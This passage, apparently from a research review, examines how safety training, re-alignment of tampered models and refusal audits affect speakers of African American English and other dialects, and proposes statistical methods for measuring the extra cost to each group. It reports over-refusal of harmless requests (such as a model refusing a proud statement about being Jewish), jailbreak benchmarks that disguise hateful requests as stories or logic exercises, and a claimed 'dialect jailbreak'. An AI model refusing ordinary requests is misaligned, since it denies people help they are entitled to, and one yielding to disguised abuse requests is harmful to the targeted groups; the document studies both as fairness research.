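*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty. Eight reward models scored paired texts differently depending on their dialect, and two showed no significant difference overall. Which dialect scored higher depended on the type of task. Words and word fragments found only in the dialect versions scored higher than those found only in the Mainstream versions. The evidence that reward models score AAE less reliably is therefore stronger than the evidence that they consistently score it lower.

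When the request was in AAE, all 17 preference models that Mire and colleagues tested scored the Mainstream English version of an answer higher than the AAE version. Training a chatbot on such scores would steer it away from AAE, even with users who write in it. Some of those users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Users with this preference may care more about whether a chatbot understands AAE than whether it writes in it.

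### What alignment did to other varieties of English

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after alignment, the whole process that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The models had to name a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

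Before alignment, the models guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point between varieties of English. Afterwards, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and preference training had much less effect. In one case, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English.

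Alignment improved the models for speakers of all three varieties, and it may not have created the whole gap between them. The original models may already have understood American English better, but a model that almost always fails at the game can't show much difference between groups. Indian and Nigerian players may also have referred to things that the models knew less about. AAE wasn't one of the varieties tested.

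*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measures how often a model called OLMo-2-7B matches a user's way of writing at each stage of training. The rate for British spelling fell from 0.171 before alignment to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training. The rate for AAE features fell from 0.022 to nearly zero after supervised fine-tuning. Alignment therefore made the model's replies more standard for everyone, but the AAE rate started too low to fall much. Even before alignment, the model matched the less prestigious varieties least.

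This suggests that a re-alignment method that copies or exaggerates the effects of chat training, as Bach and colleagues' method does, would also make replies more standard. But models may still differ. In a multiple-choice test in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Gemma-3 chose an AAE continuation of an AAE passage 63.4% of the time, compared with 40.1% for Phi-4.

### Whether safety carries over

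Safety training mostly uses Mainstream English, so its effects might be weaker in AAE. In a small pilot experiment, the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model behaved almost equally well in both dialects. But a version trained on bad medical advice in Mainstream English behaved better on most of the same requests when they were written in AAE. The pilot used one model family and few prompts, and a chatbot wrote the AAE versions, so the difference could be due to their wording. Deliberate training can also make a model's safety depend on dialect.

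If bad behavior learned in Mainstream English carries over only partly to AAE, the refusals a model relearns during re-alignment could too. Re-alignment would then protect AAE speakers less, even if it caused no extra refusals of harmless requests. Research on other languages gives this idea some support.

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight other languages and fine-tuned small chat models on one language at a time. The study covered 357 models, including the originals. The table shows how often three of the smallest models complied with harmful requests in English.

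| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English examples | After Portuguese examples | After Hindi examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The language of the fine-tuning examples changed how much safety a model lost, even though the content was the same. The Qwen model seems to have become safer, but it also complied with fewer ordinary requests, so its quality may have been falling. The language of the test also mattered. A larger Gemma model, with 4 billion weights, hardly changed on English requests after fine-tuning in English, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

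An organization that fine-tuned a chatbot on AAE messages and then checked its safety only in Mainstream English could miss a similar problem. The effect would probably be smaller, because AAE shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with Mainstream English. Hawkins and colleagues tested no English dialects, and most of their models were far smaller than the ones companies usually offer.

Studies that train models for safety in one language and test them in others give mixed results. The safety vector that Bhardwaj and colleagues built from English questions also worked in Chinese and Vietnamese. But *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 European languages, found that preference training in English alone wasn't enough to make models safe in the others. Training in several languages improved safety without reducing general performance.

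### Safety training in Singlish

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, carried out safety training in a marginalized variety of English. They chose Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, with words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. They used SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages that had no specific safety training. They turned harmless and toxic Singlish posts from local forums into requests. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the toxic ones with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms.

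The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of preference training. DPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, which they had only for the toxic requests. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, so the researchers could also use good answers to harmless requests.

| Training | Toxic answers to toxic requests | Harmless requests refused |
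|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on toxic and harmless requests | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on toxic requests only | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on toxic requests only | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| DPO on toxic requests only | 7.4% | 69.4% |

The two KTO rows are the most useful on dialect because they use the same method after the same fine-tuning. Leaving harmless Singlish out of the last stage made the model refuse 30 times as many harmless requests and barely reduced toxicity. Safety training in a dialect doesn't have to harm its speakers much, but it can if the training includes only toxic examples of the dialect.

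The toxicity rates in the table may be too high. The model in the third row refused 99.6% of toxic requests, yet a classifier built for Singlish marked 8.7% of the model's answers as toxic. At least 8.3% of the answers were therefore counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because some refusals repeated the offensive words.

This result is encouraging for AAE, but it took 25,000 Singlish examples and a toxicity classifier built for Singlish. Lim and colleagues also didn't measure refusals of the same harmless requests in standard English, so we can't tell from the 1.0% whether Singlish requests were refused more often.

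### From an ingredient to a finished defense

A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues found that Starling's reward model rated nearly every other country more negatively than the United States, yet the chatbot trained with it didn't seem to pick up the bias. A reward model's errors on AAE might also fail to carry over to a chatbot, but Mire and colleagues tested only reward models and did not train new chatbots with them. Many repairs, including safety vectors and Safe LoRA, don't use a separate reward model.

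The link from refusal training to over-refusal is better established, and Xue and colleagues showed it in models that had already lost their refusals. Lim and colleagues showed that harmless examples in a dialect can keep refusals low for that dialect, but they started with a model that had no safety training to restore. Neither study compared a dialect with Mainstream English. An experiment could combine the two approaches by re-aligning an uncensored model with and without harmless AAE examples, then giving both versions the same harmless requests in AAE and Mainstream English.

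## Audits of released models: who is refused and who is protected

A repair that matches the original model as closely as the two-teacher method of Guo, Ma and colleagues would also bring back how that model treated each group. Audits, in which researchers send prompts to a finished model and sort its answers, therefore give a rough picture of what re-alignment restores.

### Harmless prompts that mention a group

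Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with public weights on four collections of prompts. ToxiGen has about 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, half of them toxic. OR-Bench has about 81,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless but many of them dangerous-sounding. XSTest adds 450 questions, and BOLD about 7,200 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia. The models produced more than 7.1 million responses, which another language model sorted into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. Two rates describe each model:

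Over-refusal = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

Harmful compliance = P(unsafe answer | toxic prompt)

Across the 21 models, those that refused more were not safer overall, and the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. The table shows OR-Bench results for four of the models.

| Model | Toxic prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
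| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both, so a model can be safe without frequent mistaken refusals. But the correlation is across models that different companies trained in different ways, so it doesn't show that a repair can make one model refuse more harmful requests without changing its other answers. In the refusal training experiments, refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals often rose together.

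Comparing groups is harder, because a group's raw refusal rate depends on which prompts a collection happens to contain. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about Muslims are toxic but only 40% of those about women, the model will refuse 32% of the prompts about Muslims and 23% of those about women, although it treats both groups the same. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix:

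Adjusted rate for group C = Σₜ P(refusal | C, t) × P(t)

Δ = P(refusal | C) − adjusted rate for C

Here t is either toxic or harmless, and P(t) is its share of the whole collection. If the collection is half toxic and half harmless, both adjusted rates in the example are 27.5%, so Δ is 4.5 percentage points for Muslims and −4.5 for women.

The "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap", Δ, is the part of a refusal rate that comes from the mix of prompts, so despite its name it doesn't measure bias. A model that refused every harmless prompt about one group could still have a Δ of zero. The paper's results table labels positive values as over-protection, which doesn't follow from the formula. Checking for bias requires comparing the adjusted rates themselves, or the rates for harmless prompts alone.

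The largest Δ in that table is 1.16 points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disability, so the mix of prompts explains little of the difference between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall. These rates exclude toxic prompts, but the harmless prompts about different groups still differ in content. For example, those about Jewish people may mention persecution more often.

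Some of the refusals are plainly mistakes. One prompt opened with "Imma be real for a second" and ended with "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish". Llama-3-8B replied that it could not write something people might see as discriminatory. "Imma" is common in AAE, so we can't tell from this one example whether the topic or the wording caused the refusal. Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B refused 2.0% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts, compared with 17.1% for Llama-3-8B.

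GPT-5.2, a newer commercial model, showed a similar pattern. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked it to complete 4,900 short sentence openings about different groups, in English and in Swahili translation. It refused 169 in English, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

The paper gives GPT-5.2's refusal rate for "Black person" as 17.8%, but this is probably an error. Each term had 50 openings, and no whole number out of 50 gives 17.8%. However, 30 of the 169 refusals is 17.8%, which would mean that GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 openings about a Black person, or 60%. Some of those refusals are defensible, since an opening such as "A Black person tends to" invites a stereotype. But a model that refuses for that reason should refuse just as often for other groups, and in Swahili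 too.

### Stated identity and dialect

These audits vary whom a prompt mentions. Haq and Saldías instead varied what users say about themselves and, separately, how they write. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics from BOLD and asked two models to complete each one under six conditions. In three conditions, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), Singlish or Mainstream English. The sentence to complete was always in Mainstream English.

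Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. The table shows how often Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the sentence.

| Condition | Sentences not completed |
|---|---|
| User states that he is Black | 28.9% |
| User states that he is White | 20.7% |
| User states that he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Instruction in AAE, no introduction | 5.4% |
| Instruction in Singlish, no introduction | 0.8% |
| Instruction in Mainstream English, no introduction | 4.5% |

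Singlish lowered refusals, but AAE neither clearly raised nor clearly lowered them. Haq and Saldías call the low rates for both a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past the model's safeguards, but the last row of the table undermines this for AAE. When the user gave no introduction, Gemma also completed nearly every sentence with the instruction in Mainstream English. Leaving out the introduction therefore explains almost all of the drop from 28.9% to 5.4% for AAE. The remaining difference, 119 failures in AAE and 100 in Mainstream English out of 2,201 sentences each, could easily be chance.

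The user's stated race had a clearer effect. Gemma completed 706 of the sentences under some conditions but not others, so the content of the sentences alone can't explain its failures. The 706 include sentences where any introduction caused a failure, regardless of the race stated. Even so, within this set Gemma failed significantly more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White.

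It is less clear that safety training was responsible. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures, only 38 were outright refusals, and these were more common for the White user (15) than for the Black user (7). In the other cases, Gemma usually asked for the full prompt, which was a reasonable reply to fragments such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Black users still get worse service if they have to explain themselves more often. But the experiment included no version of Gemma without safety training, so this habit of asking could have come from ordinary instruction training.

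Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, audited older models and recent ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They asked each model questions from national election surveys and varied the race, gender, age, education and political views given in a short description of the user.

| Model | Questions refused | Race refused most often |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Indigenous, 43% |
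| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | White, 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | White, 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Differences under 5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Differences under 5 points |

The disadvantage for Indigenous users in Llama 3.1 8B had mostly disappeared in Llama 4 Scout, which refused them 11.2% of the time and White users slightly more often. Claude Haiku 5.5's refusal rate varied more with users' stated politics than with their race. The model refused 25.5% of questions from conservative users, 16.2% from liberal users and 11.9% from users described as neutral. It refused 72% of the time on abortion. A developer may well want a model to decline to take sides on that topic, but not to do so more often for some users than for others. All the users in this audit wrote in standard English, so it provides no evidence about how current models treat other dialects.

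One or two models often account for nearly all the refusals in an audit, as Gemma did in Haq and Saldías's. In *VISTA* (2026), which tested six models on photographs of people, four refused at most 2.2% of the time, but Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the picture showed an Asian person and 35.4% when it showed a Black person. The refusals that a repair restores will therefore depend heavily on the model, and a developer can't assume that one model's pattern applies to another.

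### Requests for abuse

A model can also fail a group by agreeing to write abuse about it. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, built a test called MiJaBench to compare how readily models do this for different groups. It contains 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese, each designed to trick a model into writing hateful text about one of 16 groups. A language model wrote each prompt by disguising a hateful statement, for example as part of a story or a logic exercise. There are about 2,000 prompts per group in each language.

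The researchers ran the prompts on 14 models and had three language models, one of them also among the 14, vote on whether each response was safe. These votes matched human judgments in 90.5% of a test sample. The defense rate, which is the share of responses judged safe, differed by up to 42% between groups within a single model. *The Selective Safety Trap*, an abstract, describes a test of the same size on 16 groups and reports a maximum difference of 33%, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the ranking of the groups. The table shows how far seven groups were from the average defense rate, in percentage points.

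| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Even the best-protected groups were not well protected. Qwen-3-32B gave safe responses to 31% of the prompts aimed at Black people, 8% of those aimed at people with physical disabilities and 7% of those aimed at people with mental disabilities. These prompts were designed to defeat safeguards, so safe responses to ordinary hateful requests would be more common.

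Brito and colleagues' prompts started from different hateful statements for each group, although they describe the attacks as identical. If the statements about Black people were more blatant, they would have been easier for models to recognize. Khorramrouz and Levy avoided this problem by writing 800 requests with a blank for the target and filling it with each of 41 groups. Three older models refused most often when the target was transgender, Jewish, Muslim or Mexican, and least often when it was men, Americans or Taoists. Only GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Khorramrouz and Levy did not include disability.

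The evidence that models protect disabled people least comes mainly from MiJaBench. Al Hasan and Biswas draw the same conclusion, but their figures support it for only one model, Airavata, which complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, more than for any other group. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 0.05% of them, its lowest rate for any group.

Larger models had wider gaps between groups in MiJaBench, partly because a model that blocks almost nothing can't protect one group much more than another. Qwen-3-1.7B, for example, had a defense rate of only 2%, with hardly any variation between groups. But Llama-3.2-1B had a higher defense rate (36%) than the much larger Qwen-3-32B, and slightly less variation between groups.

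Brito and colleagues then trained that small Llama model to prefer refusals over the abuse it had written. They left out every prompt about Native Americans, yet the defense rate for Native Americans rose from 32% to 73%. This suggests that re-alignment can protect groups that its safety examples don't mention. But the test included no harmless prompts, so it couldn't show whether the model had learned to refuse anything that mentioned a minority or was written in the elaborate style of these attacks.

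### Over-refused and under-protected

The same model can mistakenly refuse harmless prompts about a group and comply with toxic ones. Llama-3.1-8B had its highest rate of mistaken refusals on prompts about Jewish people. It also complied with 0.19% of toxic prompts about them, compared with 0.04% for Muslims and 0.11% overall. Only toxic prompts about women had a higher compliance rate, at 0.20%.

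The finding about mistaken refusals is much firmer than the one about protection. A compliance rate of 0.19% is about 19 unsafe answers. When Al Hasan and Biswas had a second language model judge the responses, Llama-3.1-8B's overall compliance rate came out at 1.12%, ten times as high. Across models, the correlation between the two judges' results was 0.990 for refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful compliance rates. Their ratings differed mainly on answers that combined a disclaimer with some help.

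The two failures can also hurt different members of a group. A mistaken refusal affects the person using the model, such as a Jewish student who wants help with an essay about her family. Missing protection affects the people the abuse reaches, who may never have used a chatbot, so surveys of users would miss many of them.

For the same reason, leaving a tampered model unrepaired also harms people. If fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, anyone can use it to write abuse about Black, gay or disabled people. A developer who skipped re-alignment to spare AAE speakers some mistaken refusals might leave many of those speakers, and their neighbors, less protected from racist abuse.

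A wider gap in protection doesn't always mean that a group is worse off. Suppose a tampered model had Qwen-3-1.7B's defense rate of about 2% for every group, and a repair gave it the rates of Qwen-3-32B. The gap between Black people and people with mental disabilities would grow from almost nothing to 24 percentage points, but the defense rate for people with mental disabilities would still rise from about 2% to 7%. The repair's benefits would be shared unfairly, which is a good reason to improve the repair but not to leave the model as it was.

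Low rates of harmful output can be misleading when a model misinterprets what the user wrote. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. It warns that a model may produce little harm in Yoruba because it misinterprets the request. This problem should be smaller for AAE, which is far closer to the English that models handle well, but a model that misread a threat in AAE could still give a harmless answer by accident.

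### One model at one time

Audits compare groups within a finished model, so they can't show which stage of training caused a difference. The 16.32% refusal rate for harmless prompts about Jewish people might come from pretraining data, a filter, safety training or some combination. Only a comparison with a tampered version of the model could show whether re-alignment contributed.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare refusals by dialect before and after further training. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 42% of prompts based on tweets in AAE and 39% of those based on tweets in Mainstream English. The usual reason given was that the model shouldn't profile or judge a person, which was often sensible. After fine-tuning meant to make the model treat the dialects alike, it refused 5.46% of the AAE prompts and 2.85% of the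 Mainstream English ones.

The gap in refusal rates between the two dialects shrank slightly, from 3 percentage points to 2.6, so by the definition of disparate cost, AAE speakers lost nothing. But refusals went from 1.08 times as likely for AAE before the training to 1.9 times as likely afterwards. This shows that further training can change refusal rates by different proportions for two dialects. It doesn't show what re-alignment would do, because this training made refusals rarer, while re-alignment is meant to restore them.

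Comparing a model before and after a repair could still miss the harm if the comparison relied on ordinary bias tests, because some of these discard refusals before scoring. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. International sanctions might explain some of that difference. When the researchers put the refusals back and ran seven bias-scoring tools on all the answers, none of the tools identified the unequal refusals.

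Several tools measured less bias against North Koreans once the refusals were included, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive. One tool's bias score rose, but only because its list of hurtful words included "can", which matched the "can" in "I can't". A repair that made a model refuse one group more often could therefore improve the model's bias score.

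## How to measure the cost to each group

To find out whether a defense costs AAE speakers more than others, researchers would have to run the same model with and without the defense, on the same requests in both varieties. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) did something close to this for whole languages. It compared each of four large chat models with a copy whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, in English and five other languages, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The paper measured the cost of safety training in each language as the share of questions on which the judge preferred the edited copy's answer. It then subtracted the English share to get that language's extra cost.

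With Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, speakers of the other languages generally lost more from safety training than English speakers did. With Qwen3 they often lost less, apparently because its safety training had little effect outside English. Yoon and colleagues left AAE to future work and tested no repaired models, but their design could cover both with only small changes.

### A difference in differences

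The study would use three versions of a model: the original, a tampered copy, and the same copy after repair. Each version would get the same harmless and harmful requests, each written in both AAE and Mainstream English. Because both wordings of a request mean the same thing, the study would not need to correct for a different mix of prompts in each dialect. Al Hasan and Biswas made that correction with their toxicity-adjusted gap.

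The test should include some harmless requests that sound dangerous. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary tasks rarely trigger a model's safety training, so a test made up only of recipes and homework would miss much of the training's cost. The test should also include ordinary requests, because refusal training can affect even school mathematics.

Let B be the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Then:

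Disparate cost = [B(restored, AAE) − B(tampered, AAE)] − [B(restored, Mainstream) − B(tampered, Mainstream)]

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. For a data filter, the comparison uses a model trained on the filtered data instead of the restored model, and one trained without the filter instead of the tampered model.

Here is an invented example.

| Harmless requests refused | Tampered model | Restored model | Change |
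|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 6% | 15% | +9 points |
| Mainstream English | 4% | 7% | +3 points |

The repair made the model refuse more harmless requests from everyone, but AAE speakers lost six points more. Whether a study could detect those six points depends on its size. If each of the four rates comes from its own sample of n independent requests, the standard error is:

SE = √[ Σ p(1 − p) / n ]

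The sum is over the four rates p. With 200 requests per cell, the standard error is about 3.8 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 13.4. This interval includes zero, so the result could be due to chance. With 800 requests per cell, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points and the interval runs from 2.3 to 9.7.

Giving every model the same requests makes the test more sensitive, because researchers can calculate the difference in differences for each request and then average the results. This removes much of the noise from some requests being more provocative than others. If the repair in the example only added refusals, the standard error with 200 matched requests would be at most 2.4 points, and the smaller test might be enough. Real repairs may also remove some refusals, so planning for 800 would be safer.

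Researchers should publish all four rates as well as the final figure. In the example, refusals rise by a factor of 2.5 in AAE and 1.75 in Mainstream English, so the increase is larger in AAE whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Sometimes the two measures give different results. If refusals rise from 2% to 6% in AAE and from 10% to 15% in Mainstream English, the AAE increase is smaller in percentage points (4 versus 5) but larger as a ratio (3 versus 1.5). The separate rates also show whether any group ended up worse off, since a gap can grow while every group gains, as Ryan and colleagues found.

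### Which model to compare with

The six points in the example are measured against the tampered model, so they show only what the repair changed. Determining whether the defense left AAE speakers worse off than they were before the tampering requires a comparison with the original model.

Suppose the original model refused 14% of the harmless AAE requests and 7% of the Mainstream English ones. Its gap was seven points and the restored model's is eight, so only one point of the six-point increase over the tampered model is new. The other five were part of the original gap and returned with the refusals. If the original had refused 7% and 5%, all six points would be new, and a better repair might avoid them. Users of the tampered model would notice the same change in either case, but in the first case the developer would need to improve the original safety training.

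Comparing a repaired model only with the tampered model can make the repair appear to have introduced a bias that it merely restored. Tampering often removes nearly all refusals, and a model that refuses nobody has no refusal gap between groups. The disparate cost measured against such a model is therefore the restored model's entire gap, whether the original model already had it or the repair introduced it.

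A repair also involves extra training, which could affect a dialect regardless of what the training examples contain. To control for this, Yoon and colleagues trained two chat models from the same pretrained Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples, so only the safety examples could explain a difference between the models. The judge preferred the model without safety training on 57.9% of English questions and on an average of 41.6% of questions in four other languages.

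This matches the results from the edited copies of Qwen3, which supports using edited copies. But in the Qwen3 family, the cost already tended to be higher for English speakers, so the experiment doesn't confirm that it is usually higher for speakers of other languages. The experiment also suggests that re-alignment on Mainstream English examples could have a higher cost for Mainstream English speakers while protecting AAE speakers less.

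A re-alignment study could use the same control by training one tampered copy of the model on safety examples and another on an equal number of ordinary examples. For a pretraining filter, the equivalent control is a model trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered data. Welbl and colleagues did not have this control. Because such a filter is supposed to withstand tampering, researchers should also fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered models in the same way and test them again.

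Researchers have to repeat the training to measure how much the result would vary between runs, because testing on more prompts doesn't measure that. Many repairs need only a few examples, so researchers can run them several times with different random seeds. Few could afford to repeat pretraining several times.

### Comparing many groups

The example compares two varieties chosen in advance. A study of many dialects or identity groups might instead report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, but that number is misleading because a gap can appear by chance even when a system serves every group equally well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulated groups that each had a true error rate of 10%. The table shows the average gap that resulted, in percentage points.

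| Groups compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A developer who compares ten groups of 100 cases each would typically find a gap of 9.2 points even if no real gap exists. Some group always comes last, and comparing more groups makes an extreme result more likely by chance.

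Researchers usually calculate a margin of error with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their results, allowing repeats, recalculate the gap, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps forms the interval. This method fails for the gap between the best and worst groups, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the interval never included zero when the groups were equal. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

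A permutation test instead measures how large a gap chance alone would produce:

1. Calculate the gap in the real results.
2. Shuffle the individual outcomes among the groups, keeping each group's number of cases the same.
3. Calculate the gap again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Compare the real gap with the shuffled ones. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large is the p-value.

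Leaving out Hindi, the small Qwen3Guard model's rates of flagging harmless sentences differed by 9.9 points between the best and worst of ten languages. Shuffling produced an average gap of 11.6 points, so the model may not flag harmless sentences at different rates in those languages at all. Its rates of missed hate differed by 34.7 points across the same ten languages, compared with 21.0 expected by chance, and only 1% of shuffles produced a gap of at least 34.7 points.

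For a repair, researchers would record how the model's response to each request changed in each variety, then shuffle the variety labels among the versions of that request. Because this test compares changes, a gap that existed before the repair would not count as part of its cost.

Gaps that arise by chance are larger when a test set builds many sentences from a few templates, because a model that misreads one sentence will probably misread others from the same template. The hate sentences in this test came from only about 20 templates per language, which made the expected chance gap about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent sentences. Researchers should therefore shuffle whole templates, and write more templates rather than more variations on each.

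Sabadin and colleagues calculate that 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting that one group's error rate is 10 points above a baseline of 10%. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 cases per group. These figures apply to the error rates of a single system, and measuring changes between two models can require more cases.

Another option is to measure how much all the groups vary instead of comparing the two extremes. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this figure also comes out too high, but by an amount that researchers can calculate and subtract:

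Corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σₖ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) / nₖ

Here K is the number of groups, Yₖ is the observed rate in group k, and nₖ is its number of cases. In the earlier example of ten equal groups of 100 cases, each observed rate has a sampling variance of about 0.1 × 0.9 / 100, or 0.0009, so the rates scatter by about three percentage points around their average even though the true rates are identical. Subtracting 0.0009 brings the estimate to zero on average.

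Bootstrapping the corrected figure adds the noise a second time, since the new samples come from data that already contain sampling error. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each bootstrap sample, replacing each group's term with:

2Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) / nₖ − Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) / nₖ²

In their simulations with 100 groups, the 95% interval from this double correction contained the true variance at least 93% of the time, compared with at most 15.4% for the uncorrected interval. They also tested a program that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Its success at identifying high earners seemed to vary significantly by race and age, but after the correction the data were compatible with no variation.

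That result doesn't show that the program treated the groups equally. Some groups were tiny, and the correction only keeps researchers from overinterpreting their results. A single variance also doesn't show which group does worst, so a study should still report each group's rate, sample size and confidence interval.

### Writing requests in AAE

These calculations are useful only if the AAE requests sound like AAE. The best example to follow is *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), for which Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in logic, mathematics, programming and planning. The speakers checked that one another's rewrites sounded natural, and other people checked that the rewrites kept every number and condition. On average, the models tested solved 59.7% of the problems in Mainstream English and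 52.9% in AAE.

When Lin and colleagues used a program to insert AAE grammar into the Mainstream problems, performance fell less than it did on the AAE speakers' rewrites, even at the highest density of dialect features. The speakers had changed more than grammar; one, for example, wrote "wrap it up" where the original said "encode the answer". If dialect affects refusals as it affects reasoning, a test set made by such a program would underestimate how much a defense harms AAE speakers.

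Artificial dialect could also exaggerate the cost by confusing a model with text that nobody would write. Speakers accepted Mire and colleagues' grammar rules when judging them one at a time, but a text that applies ten rules at once may still sound wrong. Language models produce more realistic dialect. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), speakers of African American English rated one model's conversions 7.97 out of 10 for realism on average. But the sentences it converted were written by GPT-4, not by people asking a chatbot for help.

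*Not Safe for All* used GPT-5.4 to convert 4,616 image prompts into five dialects. When a different model translated them back, the meaning had barely changed. But back-translation can't show that a dialect speaker would write a prompt that asks for "soft light comin' through da window" and then specifies a 35mm lens. The researchers also had to drop every harmful prompt that the converter refused to translate into any of the dialects. A converter's safety training may therefore remove some of the prompts that are most important for a safety test.

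*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* worked in the other direction, starting with real tweets and using a model to translate them into Mainstream English and back into AAE. This produced 17,479 sets of three. If a model treats both AAE versions alike and the Mainstream one differently, dialect is a more likely explanation than a translation error. Three AAE speakers reviewed 2,000 of the sets, and all three agreed on whether the meaning was preserved in 91.3% of them. Tweets are good for measuring perplexity but are rarely requests. The collection also relies on inferred dialect, and *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that inferring group membership can substantially distort an estimated disparity.

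For refusals, the best approach is probably to describe a situation to AAE speakers from several regions and age groups and ask how they would put the request to a chatbot. Other writers could do the same in Mainstream English. The pairs would match less exactly than translations do, so speakers of both varieties would have to check that the two requests in each pair are for the same thing. Machine conversion between the varieties is good enough for a pilot.

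Models may also do worse on any unusual text, so each request should have a version in Mainstream English with spelling mistakes. *Not Safe for All* added typos to prompts until they shifted an image model's internal representation as much as dialect did. The dialect still raised flagging rates by up to 28 points more than the typos did. Lin and colleagues found that larger models did worse on AAE than on misspelled text that was about as hard to predict. If a repaired model refused AAE and misspelled requests equally often, AAE speakers would still be worse off, but the developer might fix the problem by making the model better at handling unfamiliar text.

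### Who labels reclaimed slurs

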